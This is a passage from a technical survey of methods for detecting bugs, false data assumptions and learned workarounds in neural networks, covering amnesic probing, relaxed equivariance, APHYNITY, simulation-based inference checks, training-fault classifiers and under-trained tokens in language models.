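The remaining control is to remove the information and see whether the network's answers change. Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed a general method for this in 2021, called amnesic probing. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction w, one can subtract the part of each activation vector h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Other directions may encode the same property, so the procedure trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the removal until linear probes fail. Removing any direction may harm the network, so the control removes the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues applied this procedure to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

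In the arrow example, the probe might find some trace of c in both the buggy and the corrected network. Removing c before the network combines it with the arrow should still reduce the buggy network to guessing, but it should not hurt the corrected network's performance.

For position in images, Islam and colleagues carried out a simpler version in the pooling study, setting whole channels to zero. They first ranked the 2,048 channels of a trained DeepLabv3 by how much their pooled averages changed when they mirrored a street scene, since mirroring moves objects to the other side. Then they switched off the highest-ranked channels:

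| Channels switched off | Score, highest-ranked | Score, random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

They conclude that the network relies heavily on position. The ranking has two weaknesses. First, mirroring also reverses shapes, so a channel may change because it responds to a slanting line, for example, rather than to position. The researchers checked this by mirroring the filters too, and the results were similar. Second, a channel with large activations will tend to change more than one with small activations, and switching it off removes more of the total activation, whatever the channel encodes. Comparing against channels with equally large average activations, rather than random channels, would control for this.

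A further experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers ranked channels by how much more they responded to pedestrians on the left than on the right, then made a second ranking for the reverse. Switching off the ten strongest left channels lowered the score in the left half of the picture by 0.6 points, while switching off the ten strongest right channels lowered that same score by 0.08. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain where the damage occurred unless the network uses these channels for particular regions.

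Shuffling text gives less specific evidence about what the model uses. Haviv and colleagues took a model without position encodings and shuffled all the words before the one it had to predict. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model certainly uses word order. But shuffling also separates words that belong together, and the model could be sensitive to that without using the absolute position that the probe detects. Removing the probe's direction from the activations would test more directly whether the model uses absolute position.

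One can also discourage a network from encoding position during training and see whether it performs worse. Islam and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the pooled averages of two shifted crops of the same picture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the network then gave the same answer for shifted pictures 85.6% of the time instead of 70.1%, and its accuracy stayed at 72.6%. Accuracy rose slightly on the larger ImageNet set, from 69.7% to 70.1%, and fell from 93.1% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Object recognition therefore seems to need little of the position information that this penalty suppresses, even though a probe can read position from the same kind of network.

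## Testing whether an assumption about the data is false

To use a probe, the tester has to guess which variable a workaround would need. This is hard when the suspected flaw is a false assumption about the data, because the network may have worked around it in a way nobody thought of. The tester can instead build a network that can depart from the assumption by an adjustable amount, train it, and measure how far it departs. If the trained network hardly departs from the assumption, the assumption is probably good enough for the task.

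Tests of an assumption about the data can show a mismatch or compensation, which are easy to confuse. A mismatch, which statisticians call misspecification, is a difference between what a model assumes about the data and how the data arise. Compensation is what a network has learned to do about a mismatch. A workaround requires compensation, but a mismatch can exist without it, for example when the network never trained on the data that contradict the assumption.

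### Symmetry with adjustable weights

A function is equivariant under a transformation if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. For example, rotating a map of winds by 90° should rotate the forecast by 90°, provided nothing in the landscape favours one direction. Designers can build this symmetry into a layer by making it apply the same filter in every orientation. The assumption that the data has this symmetry is false if, for example, the network has to predict smoke that always rises towards the top of the picture.

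In that case a strictly symmetric network must make errors. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, define the equivariance error of a function f as the largest value of

‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖

over all inputs x and transformations g. They prove that, if the transformations preserve lengths, a strictly equivariant network is wrong by at least half this amount on some input. Suppose the correct answer is 10 for a picture and 4 for its mirror image, and the network has to give both the same answer. The best compromise is 7, which is wrong by 3 each time.

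Their remedy, relaxed group convolution, gives each transformation its own weight. In the version used by Wang, Hofgard and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution*, the first layer calculates

output(x, h) = Σ_y f(y) Σ_l w_l(h) ψ_l(h⁻¹(y − x)).

Here f(y) is the input at position y, x is the output position, and h is a transformation, such as a rotation by 90°. The term h⁻¹(y − x) makes the layer apply filter ψ_l in the orientation h. Without the weights w_l(h), this is an ordinary group convolution, which treats all orientations alike. These weights all start at the same value, so the network is exactly symmetric before training.

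A two-pixel picture, with a on the left and b on the right, shows how the weights separate. The filter reads the left pixel and its mirror image reads the right one, so the output is w₁a + w₂b. Both weights start at 2. If the correct answer is 2a + 2b, the error is zero and the weights don't change. If the correct answer is 3a + b, the error is b − a, and the gradients of the squared error are 2(b − a)a for w₁ and 2(b − a)b for w₂. When a and b are unrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradients average −2 and +2. Training therefore raises w₁ and lowers w₂ until they reach 3 and 1.

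Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for a network that learns to turn an input into a target. If a transformation leaves both the input and the target unchanged, its weight has the same gradient as the weight for no transformation, so the two weights stay equal. The proof assumes equal starting weights and a squared-error loss, and covers two layers with a single set of filters. They also claim the converse, that a broken symmetry always separates the weights. This is likely in practice, but their proof compares sums whose terms differ, and such sums can still be equal by coincidence.

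The researchers tested the method on barium titanate, a crystal with the symmetry of a cube at high temperatures. A cube has 48 symmetries, counting rotations, reflections and no change at all. When the crystal cools to about 120 °C, its titanium ions move off centre and some of these symmetries disappear. They trained a three-layer network to turn the cubic structure into the cooler one. The weights that stayed equal to the weight for no transformation belonged to exactly the 8 symmetries the cooler crystal keeps. For a phase at still lower temperatures, they belonged to the 4 that remain. The test was easy, with one noise-free input and one target each time, but the network identified the remaining symmetries without being given them in advance.

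To express the departure as one number, Wang and colleagues average how far the weights are from the weight for no transformation, w_l(e):

(1 / L|G|) Σ_l Σ_g |w_l(g) − w_l(e)|,

where L is the number of filters and |G| the number of transformations. In the two-pixel example, it is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. Larger inputs also change the size of the weights, so the weights need rescaling before anyone compares layers.

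### Why better accuracy is not enough

It is tempting to skip the weights and simply check whether the network improves when it no longer has to obey the assumption. Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of layer on reconstructing fine detail in turbulent flows. In channel flow, the walls and the pressure difference break the rotational symmetry. Isotropic flow has no preferred direction, so the assumption holds for the data as a whole. The numbers are average errors, so lower is better:

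| Layers | Channel flow | Isotropic flow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 0.0260 | 0.122 |
| Strictly symmetric | 0.0254 | 0.112 |
| Relaxed | 0.0244 | 0.100 |

Relaxing the symmetry reduced the error by 4% for channel flow, where the assumption was false, and by 11% for isotropic flow, where it was true, so a lower error did not show that the assumption was false. The two cases could be told apart from the weights, which varied greatly for channel flow and stayed almost constant for isotropic flow. The researchers suspect that the extra weights also make training easier, which would explain an improvement even where the assumption is true.

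Unequal weights are ambiguous too, because the asymmetry may be in the correct answers or only in how often different inputs occur. Suppose the correct answer in the two-pixel example is a + b, which is symmetric, but the left pixel has variance 4 and the right pixel has variance 1. If both weights start at 0.5, their average gradients are −4 and −1, so w₁ rises faster, although both eventually reach 1. Someone who stopped training early would find unequal weights and could wrongly conclude that the task was asymmetric.

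Wang and colleagues detected asymmetry in the inputs without any training. They passed the channel flow through strictly symmetric networks with random weights and compared the outputs for different orientations instead of averaging them. The pattern was similar to the one from trained relaxed weights. An untrained network cannot have learned to compensate, so this test shows only that the data don't match the assumed symmetry.

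When the correct answers are asymmetric, the network learns a departure from symmetry, and one can test whether it uses that departure. The researchers trained a relaxed network on two smoke simulations, one with an upward force and one with a downward force. Its weights for 0° and 180° became equal, as did those for 90° and 270°. The researchers then swapped the two pairs in the last layer and gave the network smoke moving sideways. Its prediction error was 0.79 over the first 30 steps and 1.12 over the next 20, compared with 0.645 for the original network on the original simulations. This suggests that the weights control the direction. A comparison with the unaltered network on the same sideways smoke would be stronger evidence, but the researchers do not report one.

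The relaxed network therefore compensates, but by a means that the researchers built into it. The strictly symmetric network it replaces may have had no way to compensate, or may have found one by accident, as convolutional networks do when they read position from zero padding. In the 2022 study, Wang and colleagues made ten sets of smoke simulations that departed increasingly from rotational symmetry. The equivariance error of a relaxed network, of a slightly different design, rose with that of the data, while the strict network's error stayed at zero. The strict network had evidently not worked around its constraint, so its mismatch with the data made its predictions worse.

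### A correction for a missing term

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on a swinging pendulum, with one weight for time running forwards and one for time running backwards. The weights stayed equal without friction and separated with it. This shows that the motion is not reversible, but not which term is missing from the equation. To find that, one can keep the assumed equation and let a neural network add whatever it lacks, the approach taken by Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*. Their method, APHYNITY, writes the rate of change of a system's state X as

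dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X),

where F_p is the assumed physical equation, with coefficients to be estimated, and F_a is the neural correction.

Let θ be the pendulum's angle, θ′ its speed and θ″ its acceleration. With friction, the true equation is

θ″ = −ω₀² sin θ − αθ′,

where ω₀ sets the rate of swinging and α the strength of the friction. Someone who forgets friction assumes θ″ = −a sin θ and estimates a from the data. To match the true motion, the correction to the acceleration must be

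c = (a − ω₀²) sin θ − αθ′.

If a has the correct value, ω₀², the first term vanishes and the correction is −αθ′, the missing friction. But the data alone do not determine a. Take ω₀² = 1 and α = 0.2, and consider the moment when θ = 0.5 and θ′ = 1:

| Estimated a | Assumed equation | Correction | Total acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.68 |
| 2 | −0.96 | +0.28 | −0.68 |

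All three fit equally well at every moment. In the second row, the network supplies half the effect of gravity, so its correction looks like evidence of a much larger mistake than a missing friction term.

APHYNITY chooses among these splits by making the correction as small as possible. It minimises the norm ‖F_a‖, the root of the summed squares of the correction over the training data, subject to the condition that the combined equation reproduces the observed motion. Yin and colleagues prove that only one split is then best if the permitted physical equations always include exactly one that is nearest to the truth, a condition met in all their experiments. In practice, the program minimises

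‖F_a‖ + λ × (error of the predicted trajectories)

and increases λ as training proceeds, by an amount proportional to the remaining error. Matching the observations thus becomes steadily more important than keeping the correction small.

A unique split is not necessarily the physically correct one. Setting the derivative of the squared norm with respect to a to zero gives

a − ω₀² = α × mean(θ′ sin θ) / mean(sin² θ).

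This is zero only if θ′ and sin θ are uncorrelated in the training data. Suppose a pendulum with the values above starts from rest, makes small swings and eventually stops. The best a is then about 0.96 instead of 1, and the correction is about −0.04θ − 0.2θ′, which is nearly pure friction. The error in the period is only 2%, but it can be much larger with heavier friction. Yin and colleagues conclude that a comes out exactly right in an example with α = 2, but it would not, because the angle and speed are strongly correlated along the example's single trajectory.

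### What the size of the correction means

In their experiment, Yin and colleagues simulated 25 swings of a pendulum with friction, added a little noise, and trained networks with and without friction in the assumed equation. They also tried adding the correction without penalising its size. The prediction error is on a logarithmic scale, so more negative is better:

| Assumed equation | Correction | Prediction error | Error in coefficients | ‖F_a‖² |
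|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without friction | None | −0.14 | 13.2% | – |
| Without friction | Unpenalised | −7.02 | 4.5% | 148 |
| Without friction | Penalised | −7.86 | 4.0% | 132 |
| With friction | None | −8.28 | 0.45% | – |
| With friction | Unpenalised | −7.60 | 4.65% | 35.5 |
| With friction | Penalised | −8.31 | 0.39% | 8.5 |

The correction makes up for nearly all of the missing friction. The penalty matters most when the assumed equation is already complete. Without the penalty, the network learns part of what the equation already describes, the estimated coefficients become ten times less accurate, and the squared norm of the correction, ‖F_a‖², is four times larger. A tester could easily mistake the larger correction for a sign that the equation is missing something. The difference was greater still in a model of two reacting chemicals, where ‖F_a‖² with the complete equation was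 0.015 without the penalty and 0.0000015 with it.

Even with the penalty, the correction did not shrink to zero when the researchers supplied the true pendulum equation and coefficients (‖F_a‖² was still 2.3). They suggest that the network was correcting for the difference between the numerical method they used to generate the data and the one they used in training. A tester therefore needs a baseline from a case where the equation is known to be right.

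The norm also depends on how well training went. In another version, the assumed physics was a second neural network that could represent any system without friction. That includes the ideal pendulum, so the smallest possible correction can't be larger than with the ideal pendulum alone. Yet ‖F_a‖² was 623, compared with 132 for the ideal pendulum, so training had not found the smallest correction. The norm is therefore what Yin and colleagues call it, a good indication of how imperfect the assumed physics is, only if training gets close to the smallest correction.

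This test gives the most direct evidence of compensation in this section. The correction is a workaround because adding friction to the equation would make it unnecessary, though here the designers included a network for it. Plotting the correction against speed would help identify the missing term, since friction should appear as a straight line with slope −α. However, the norm does not measure capacity. The correction network had three layers of 200 units in every pendulum experiment, whether it had much to correct or almost nothing.

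### Comparing real data with simulations

In many sciences, researchers can simulate a process but cannot directly calculate which parameters produced an observation. In one form of simulation-based inference, they train a network on simulated examples with known parameters, then use it to estimate the unknown parameters behind real data. The network usually combines a summary network, which reduces each data set to a short list of numbers, with an inference network, which turns those numbers into a probability distribution over the parameters (the posterior). If the simulator is wrong, the network may still give a confident answer, with no sign that the real data differ from everything it trained on.

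Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, proposed looking for the difference in the summaries. They measure it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If s and s′ are summaries of simulated data, and r and r′ are summaries of real data, then

MMD² = mean κ(s, s′) + mean κ(r, r′) − 2 × mean κ(s, r).

The kernel κ measures similarity. A common choice is κ(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical summaries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose σ = 1, every simulated summary is 0 and every real one is 3. The first two means are 1 and the third is exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011, so MMD² is about 1.98. If the real summaries were also 0, MMD² would be 0.

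The test has four steps:

1. Train both networks on simulations, with an added penalty that makes the summaries follow a standard normal distribution, so that unusual ones are easier to recognise.
2. Draw many fresh groups of simulations, each containing as many data sets as the real sample, and calculate each group's MMD from a large reference set of simulations.
3. Find the value that only 5% of these groups exceed.
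4. Calculate the MMD for the real data and raise an alarm if it is above that value.

By construction, a correct simulator causes a false alarm 5% of the time. An extended version of the study, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), measured how often the test detects a wrong one. The researchers trained on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, then generated data from versions with one part removed:

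| Part removed | Detected from 1 time series | From 2 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| Observation process | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| Carriers of the virus | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

The figures for a single series look doubtful. Removing the observation process gave a larger typical MMD than removing the interventions (3.80 against 3.76) but a lower reported detection rate, which is odd because the test responds to large values. The figures for five series don't have this problem.

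When Schmitt and colleagues applied the test to the real German data for March and April 2020, the model passed, and they concluded that it was well specified. But they had only one real series, and according to their table, with one series a simulator without carriers would have passed 37% of the time.

### Mismatches that the summary discards

The test can only find differences that show up in the summary. In another experiment, each data set contained 100 points in a plane, and the network had to estimate the mean of each coordinate. Two summary numbers are enough for this, because the average of each coordinate contains all the relevant information. With two summary numbers, the MMD detected when the true means came from a different distribution than in training, but not when the points were more widely scattered around those means.

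The wider scatter is almost impossible to notice in the average of 100 points because it barely changes that average's variance. In training, the true means vary with a variance of 1, and the points scatter around them with a variance of 1, so the average has a variance of 1 + 1/100 = 1.01. If the scatter has four times the variance, this becomes 1 + 4/100 = 1.04. When Schmitt and colleagues gave the network four summary numbers, the MMD detected the wider scatter, but the estimates also became less accurate under the mismatch. A summary that discards the scatter can't reveal an error in it, but that error also can't make the estimates much worse. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes the same dilemma in astronomy, where richer summaries constrain the parameters more tightly and are more likely to reveal a mismatch, but make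 the inference less robust.

When the test detects a mismatch, the size of the MMD only roughly indicates how large the resulting error is. In a model of human decisions, replacing 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses raised the MMD from 0.45 to 2.68 and the error of the posterior from 0.25 to 2.66. Slow responses raised them less, to 1.18 and 0.55. But in a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, the digit 9 produced the largest MMD (5.70) and the smallest error of any unfamiliar digit (0.745). The digit 6 had the smallest MMD (3.49) but a larger error (0.973).

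### Detection without compensation

Even a large MMD shows only a mismatch between the simulated and real data. The network trained entirely on simulations, so it cannot have learned to compensate for how the real data differ. An unusual summary is the network's response to unfamiliar data and isn't evidence of wasted capacity, so someone who finds one should check the simulator before looking for a workaround in the network.

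*Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2025) covers checks for local distortions and checks of the whole model. In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) add a test of how well the simulator fits. They also change the method to estimate the parameter that brings the simulator closest to reality by a chosen measure. This parameter exists even if no parameter makes the simulator exactly right, so they can give valid confidence sets for it without assuming that the simulator is correct.

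*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) instead learns a model of the error. One of its test cases is an epidemic in which 5% of weekend infections do not appear in the records until Monday. *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses real observations whose parameters are unknown. When real data influence training in this way, the network can learn to compensate for the simulator's errors, which again raises the question of what it loses by doing so. Matched retraining with a corrected simulator could answer this by showing whether the learned error model still corrects anything.

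## Finding code errors from activations, gradients and embeddings

All the tests described so far require the tester to guess what might be wrong, by naming a variable to probe for or an assumption to relax. Software engineers have built tools that don't need this guess. They record a network's internal values during training, then use fixed rules or a classifier to decide whether the program contains an error and roughly where. Most of these tools look for training that goes wrong, so they can miss a bug that the network has compensated for, because training still goes well.

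### Rules that watch for failed training

Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, describe a tool that checks a network after every batch. It records each layer's output before and after the activation function, the loss, the accuracy, the weights and the latest change in the weights. It then applies these rules:

1. If the average of a layer's outputs, weights or weight changes is infinite or undefined, there is an error at that layer. An infinite or undefined loss is also an error.
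2. If one of these averages is exactly zero in at least a quarter of the iterations, there is an error at that layer.
3. If one of them has not changed at all over the last 50 iterations, there is an error at that layer.
4. If the loss has stopped falling and the accuracy has stopped rising for a long time, the model is not learning.
5. If training ends and none of this has happened, the program is correct.

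Wardat and colleagues tested the tool on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It detected 34 of the faults and identified the right layer or setting for 21. The checks built into Keras, the library these programs used, together detected 32 and located none. Every program was faulty, so the test did not measure how often the tool flags a correct program.

The reported location can also be wrong, because an error in one part of a network affects the others. One program used an unsuitable loss function and training algorithm, but the tool reported that the error was in the weights of the first layer.

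*Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview from the same laboratory, points out that a model with a bug often looks like one that is training slowly or learning a hard task. A bug that the network compensates for is even harder to notice. Karpathy's network with the unswapped labels would probably pass all five rules, since its activations are finite, its weights keep changing and its loss falls.

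### Gradients and curvature

*Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) displays measurements during training and leaves the judgement to a person. Ordinary training code keeps only the average gradient of a batch. Cockpit also shows how the gradients of individual examples vary and the curvature of the loss around the current weights.

One of their examples is a programmer who forgets to rescale pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The pictures look the same on screen because plotting software rescales them automatically, but a histogram of the gradients is much wider than usual. In principle, the network can compensate without extra units by making the first layer's weights 255 times smaller, but it is difficult to reach those weights by training. For the same output, their gradient is 255 times larger, while the changes they need are 255 times smaller. With plain gradient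 descent, the first layer would need a learning rate 255² = 65,025 times smaller to follow the same path as with rescaled inputs.

In another example, two networks were identical except that one used ReLU and the other used the sigmoid, which flattens out for large inputs and so passes back very small gradients. The sigmoid network trained much worse, yet histograms that pooled all the gradients in each network looked similar, because the layers near the output contain most of the parameters. Histograms for each layer showed that in several layers of the sigmoid network, many gradients were practically zero.

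Schneider and colleagues also show that two runs can have almost the same loss curve for opposite reasons. One takes tiny steps down the side of a valley in the loss, and the other jumps back and forth between its sides. To distinguish them, Cockpit fits a parabola to the loss along each step. If the lowest point is at distance m and the step has length s, the measurement is

α = s/m − 1.

α is close to −1 for a tiny step, 0 for a step that ends at the bottom, and +1 for a step that ends at the same height on the other side. In tests on four problems, every good run had a median α above 0, so some overshooting is normal.

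The internal numbers can therefore show a difference that isn't visible in the loss curve. But in each of these examples, training is slower or less stable than it should be, and Schneider and colleagues do not test a bug that leaves training normal.

### Classifiers trained on injected faults

Rules cover only the symptoms their designers thought of. A classifier can learn other patterns, but it needs thousands of examples with known faults, which researchers make by altering working programs. In *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) repaired 60 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, then made 14,652 altered versions by introducing controlled faults, such as replacing an activation function or changing the size of a filter.

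The classifier, DEFault, receives measurements from every epoch (one pass through the training data). They include the loss and accuracy, statistics of the weights, gradients and activations, the learning rate, and the use of the processor and memory. It works in three stages, mostly with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees:

1. One forest decides whether the program is faulty.
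2. Seven more forests each look for one category of fault, since a program can have several.
3. For faults in settings such as the learning rate, further forests identify the setting. For faults in the layers, the tool ranks features of the source code, such as the number of layers of each type, by how much they contributed to the verdict.

DEFault was 97% accurate at detecting faults in the test portion of this collection and 92% accurate at categorising them. On a separate benchmark of 52 real programs, the figures were 94% and 63%. If a program had several faults, correctly naming one of them counted as a success. Jahan and colleagues describe all 52 programs as faulty. If so, always answering "faulty" would have scored 100% on detection, but the reported precision of 93% implies that the test included some sound programs.

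*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) released a related collection of 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them faulty. The runs come from 59 Stack Overflow programs and cover feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks. A set of 27 automatic edits to the source code introduced the faults. For each of the seven fault categories, the table compares the median training loss over the first 18 epochs with that of sound runs, and shows how well a random forest recognised the category in programs it had not trained on. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

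| Category | Example | Faulty runs | Median training loss | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Bad learning rate | 2,571 | Recovers within about 7 epochs | 0.52 |
| Loss | Wrong loss function | 2,148 | On a different scale | 0.52 |
| Weights | Bad starting weights | 1,985 | Recovers by about epoch 13 | 0.70 |
| Layers | Wrong filter size | 1,335 | Close to normal | 0.38 |
| Optimisation | Wrong training algorithm | 1,240 | Close to normal | 0.08 |
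| Activation | ReLU removed | 312 | Does not converge | 0.00 |
| Regularisation | Dropout set to 1.0 | 254 | Close to normal | 0.46 |

Faults in the starting weights were the easiest to recognise, even though the loss eventually recovered from them. So a record of training can identify a fault even after its effect on the loss has faded. However, these runs were already known to be faulty, and the classifier only had to name the category of fault.

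Deciding whether a run was faulty at all was much harder. The random forest had an F1 score of 0.825, while labelling every run faulty scored 0.818. A fairer measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The forest scored 0.227 with measurements from the whole run and 0.150 with only those from the last epoch. Someone examining a finished network is closer to the second case.

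### What happens with unfamiliar programs

DEFault's 97% seems hard to reconcile with these results, since the two collections come from much the same source. The most important difference is probably that the *Deep4ge* test kept all runs of a program on the same side of the train-test split, whereas DEFault was tested on altered versions of programs it had also trained on. The *Deep4ge* test also used simpler, untuned classifiers, among other differences.

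To measure how much this matters, Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, used 5,542 runs from 38 programs, all with injected faults. The task was to distinguish four categories of fault from the first five epochs, so guessing gives 25%. The figures are balanced accuracies, which give each category equal weight:

| Classifier | Familiar programs | Unfamiliar programs |
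|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47% | 28% |
| Random forests with the features of DEFault and an earlier tool, DeepFD | above 65% | 32% |

The classifiers probably learned to recognise the program instead of the fault. If most faulty runs of one program have a layer fault, a classifier can predict "layer" whenever it recognises that program. Jahan confirmed that the measurements make this possible, since a classifier correctly identified which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, against 3% for guessing.

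She then shuffled the fault labels among each program's runs, so the labels no longer matched the runs but each program kept the same mix of faults. On a six-category version of the task, accuracy on familiar programs fell only from 47% to 41%, so most of that accuracy had not depended on the faults in the runs.

The fixed rules of two other tools did no better at separating faults, and their alarms did not distinguish one category from another. At least one of AutoTrainer's rules, which look for common training problems, fired in 94% of the runs. For DeepDiagnosis, a successor to DeepLocalize that looks for eight kinds of error, the figure was 100%.

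More detailed measurements can make a classifier worse on unfamiliar programs. In another task, the classifier had to find runs whose training and validation accuracy differed by at least ten percentage points. Jahan scored it by the chance that it ranked a run with such a gap above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding gradients, learning rate, activation statistics and hardware use raised the score on familiar programs from 0.874 to 0.897 but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 0.858 to 0.612. Removing the activation statistics helped more than removing any other group of measurements. The normal size of activations varies from program to program, so detecting an unusual value requires a comparison with a correct version of the same program.

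Measurements of curvature transferred better. When used to detect runs whose loss exploded, they raised the score on unfamiliar programs from 0.918 to 0.977 after a single epoch. But 96% of these runs exploded in the first epoch, so they aren't examples of a network compensating for a bug.

### Faulty programs with normal accuracy

How researchers choose faulty examples limits what these classifiers can learn about workarounds. For both *Deep4ge* and DEFault, they trained each altered program 15 times and compared its accuracies with the original's. An altered program counted as faulty only if the difference was statistically significant and at least of medium size. Jahan discarded the programs that failed this test as probably equivalent to the original, whereas Jahan and colleagues labelled them correct.

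Some of these programs may contain a change that had no effect, and others a fault for which the network had fully compensated. The accuracy test doesn't distinguish between the two, so DEFault was trained to call a fully compensated bug "correct", and *Deep4ge* has no such cases to learn from. Its sound runs may contain a few unnoticed ones, though, because Jahan checked only that the original programs ran and trained, not that their code worked as intended.

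A program can count as faulty under this test even if the network partly compensates for the bug. *Deep4ge* requires a Cohen's d of at least 0.5, where d is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the spread between repeated runs. With 15 runs of each version, significance in an ordinary t-test also requires d√(15/2) to exceed about 2.05, so d has to be at least about 0.75. If the original program averages 90% with a spread of one percentage point, an altered version that averages 89.2% counts as faulty, but one that averages 89.5% does not.

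So the collection can include faulty runs with nearly normal accuracy, but Jahan does not report how well the classifier detects them. The closest evidence comes from the layer, optimisation and regularisation faults, which make up 29% of the faulty runs and whose median loss stays close to that of sound runs. The classifier's scores for naming these faults range from 0.08 to 0.46. But normal training loss does not guarantee normal test accuracy, so the networks may not be working around even these faults.

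Some of the real bugs collected for *DeepLocalize* also had little effect on accuracy. Wardat and colleagues report accuracy before and after the repair for 32 programs. In seven, the repair raised accuracy by at most two percentage points or lowered it, in one case from 91% to 86%. One program the tool missed came from a programmer who asked why two models performed differently although both were training correctly. Wardat and colleagues explain that the program showed no numerical error or odd behaviour for the tool to detect.

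A better test would keep only the altered programs that are as accurate as the original and check whether a classifier can tell them from the original in programs it has not seen. Ablation could then help separate harmless changes from compensated faults, as with the cue in the arrow example.

### Predicting errors on individual inputs

Some monitors of internal activations look for misclassified inputs rather than code errors. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) tries to predict which images a trained ResNet-50 will misclassify. The network is 94% accurate on small images in ten categories and may have no bug.

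The monitor reads the activations at five depths and describes them by their frequencies, by their patterns at several scales, and by simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small second network then estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. The idea behind it is "spectral drift", the distance between the frequency descriptions of consecutive layers:

D_k = ‖F(A_k) − F(A_k+1)‖,

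where A_k is the activation at depth k and F is a Fourier transform calculated over short windows. Average drift was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones. With a difference this small compared with the spread, a randomly chosen wrong answer has more drift than a randomly chosen right one only about 54% of the time.

Across three training runs, the complete monitor ranked a wrong answer above a right one 79% of the time on average. The individual runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, and the second is no better than guessing. Removing the frequency description raised the first run's score to 95.8%, so the results do not show that spectral analysis helps.

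Even a reliable monitor of this kind would not find a bug that the network compensates for, because it learns how activations differ between the network's right and wrong answers, and a workaround can be active in both. In the mirrored-arrow example, the unnecessary computation makes the answers match the labels.

### Tokens that training hardly used

One fault that is easy to find after training, even in a language model that works well, is a vocabulary with tokens that hardly ever appeared in the training data. Developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, usually from a smaller collection of text. If that collection differs from the training data, such tokens can end up in the vocabulary. A famous example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some models behave strangely when it appeared in a prompt.

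*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) finds such tokens from the model's weights. Each token has a row in the input embedding matrix, which turns it into a vector, and another in the output matrix, which determines how likely the model is to produce it. Some models use the same matrix for both.

A token's input embedding row receives a gradient only when the token appears in the text. When the token is absent, weight decay, if the developers apply it to these rows, shrinks the row slightly at every step. If each step removes 0.001%, only about 0.005% of the original value remains after a million steps. The first indicator of an unused token is therefore an input row with a length close to zero.

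The output rows behave differently. The score for token i is w_i · h, where w_i is its output row and h is the model's final vector for the current position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i. With the usual loss, the gradient for w_i is

(p_i − 1)h if i is the correct next token, and p_i h if it is not.

An unused token is never correct, so training always moves its row a little in the direction of −h. All unused tokens therefore drift the same way, opposite to the average h. To detect this, Land and Bartolo average the output rows of some tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders, and call the result u. The second indicator is the cosine distance

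1 − (w_i · u) / (‖w_i‖ ‖u‖),

which is 0 if a row points in the same direction as u and 1 if it is at right angles to it. This indicator also works when the model has a single shared matrix.

Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so the next step is to test the model's behaviour. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens, leaving out those that ordinary text cannot produce and those that contain only part of a character. They then prompt the model with repetitive text that would make it very likely to output a normal token. If the suspected token's probability stays below 1% for every prompt, they count it as confirmed.

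| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the dataset used to build it. GPT-NeoX has 10 confirmed tokens, and OLMo has 178. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. These models differ in other ways too, but a mismatch between tokenizer and training data would produce this pattern.

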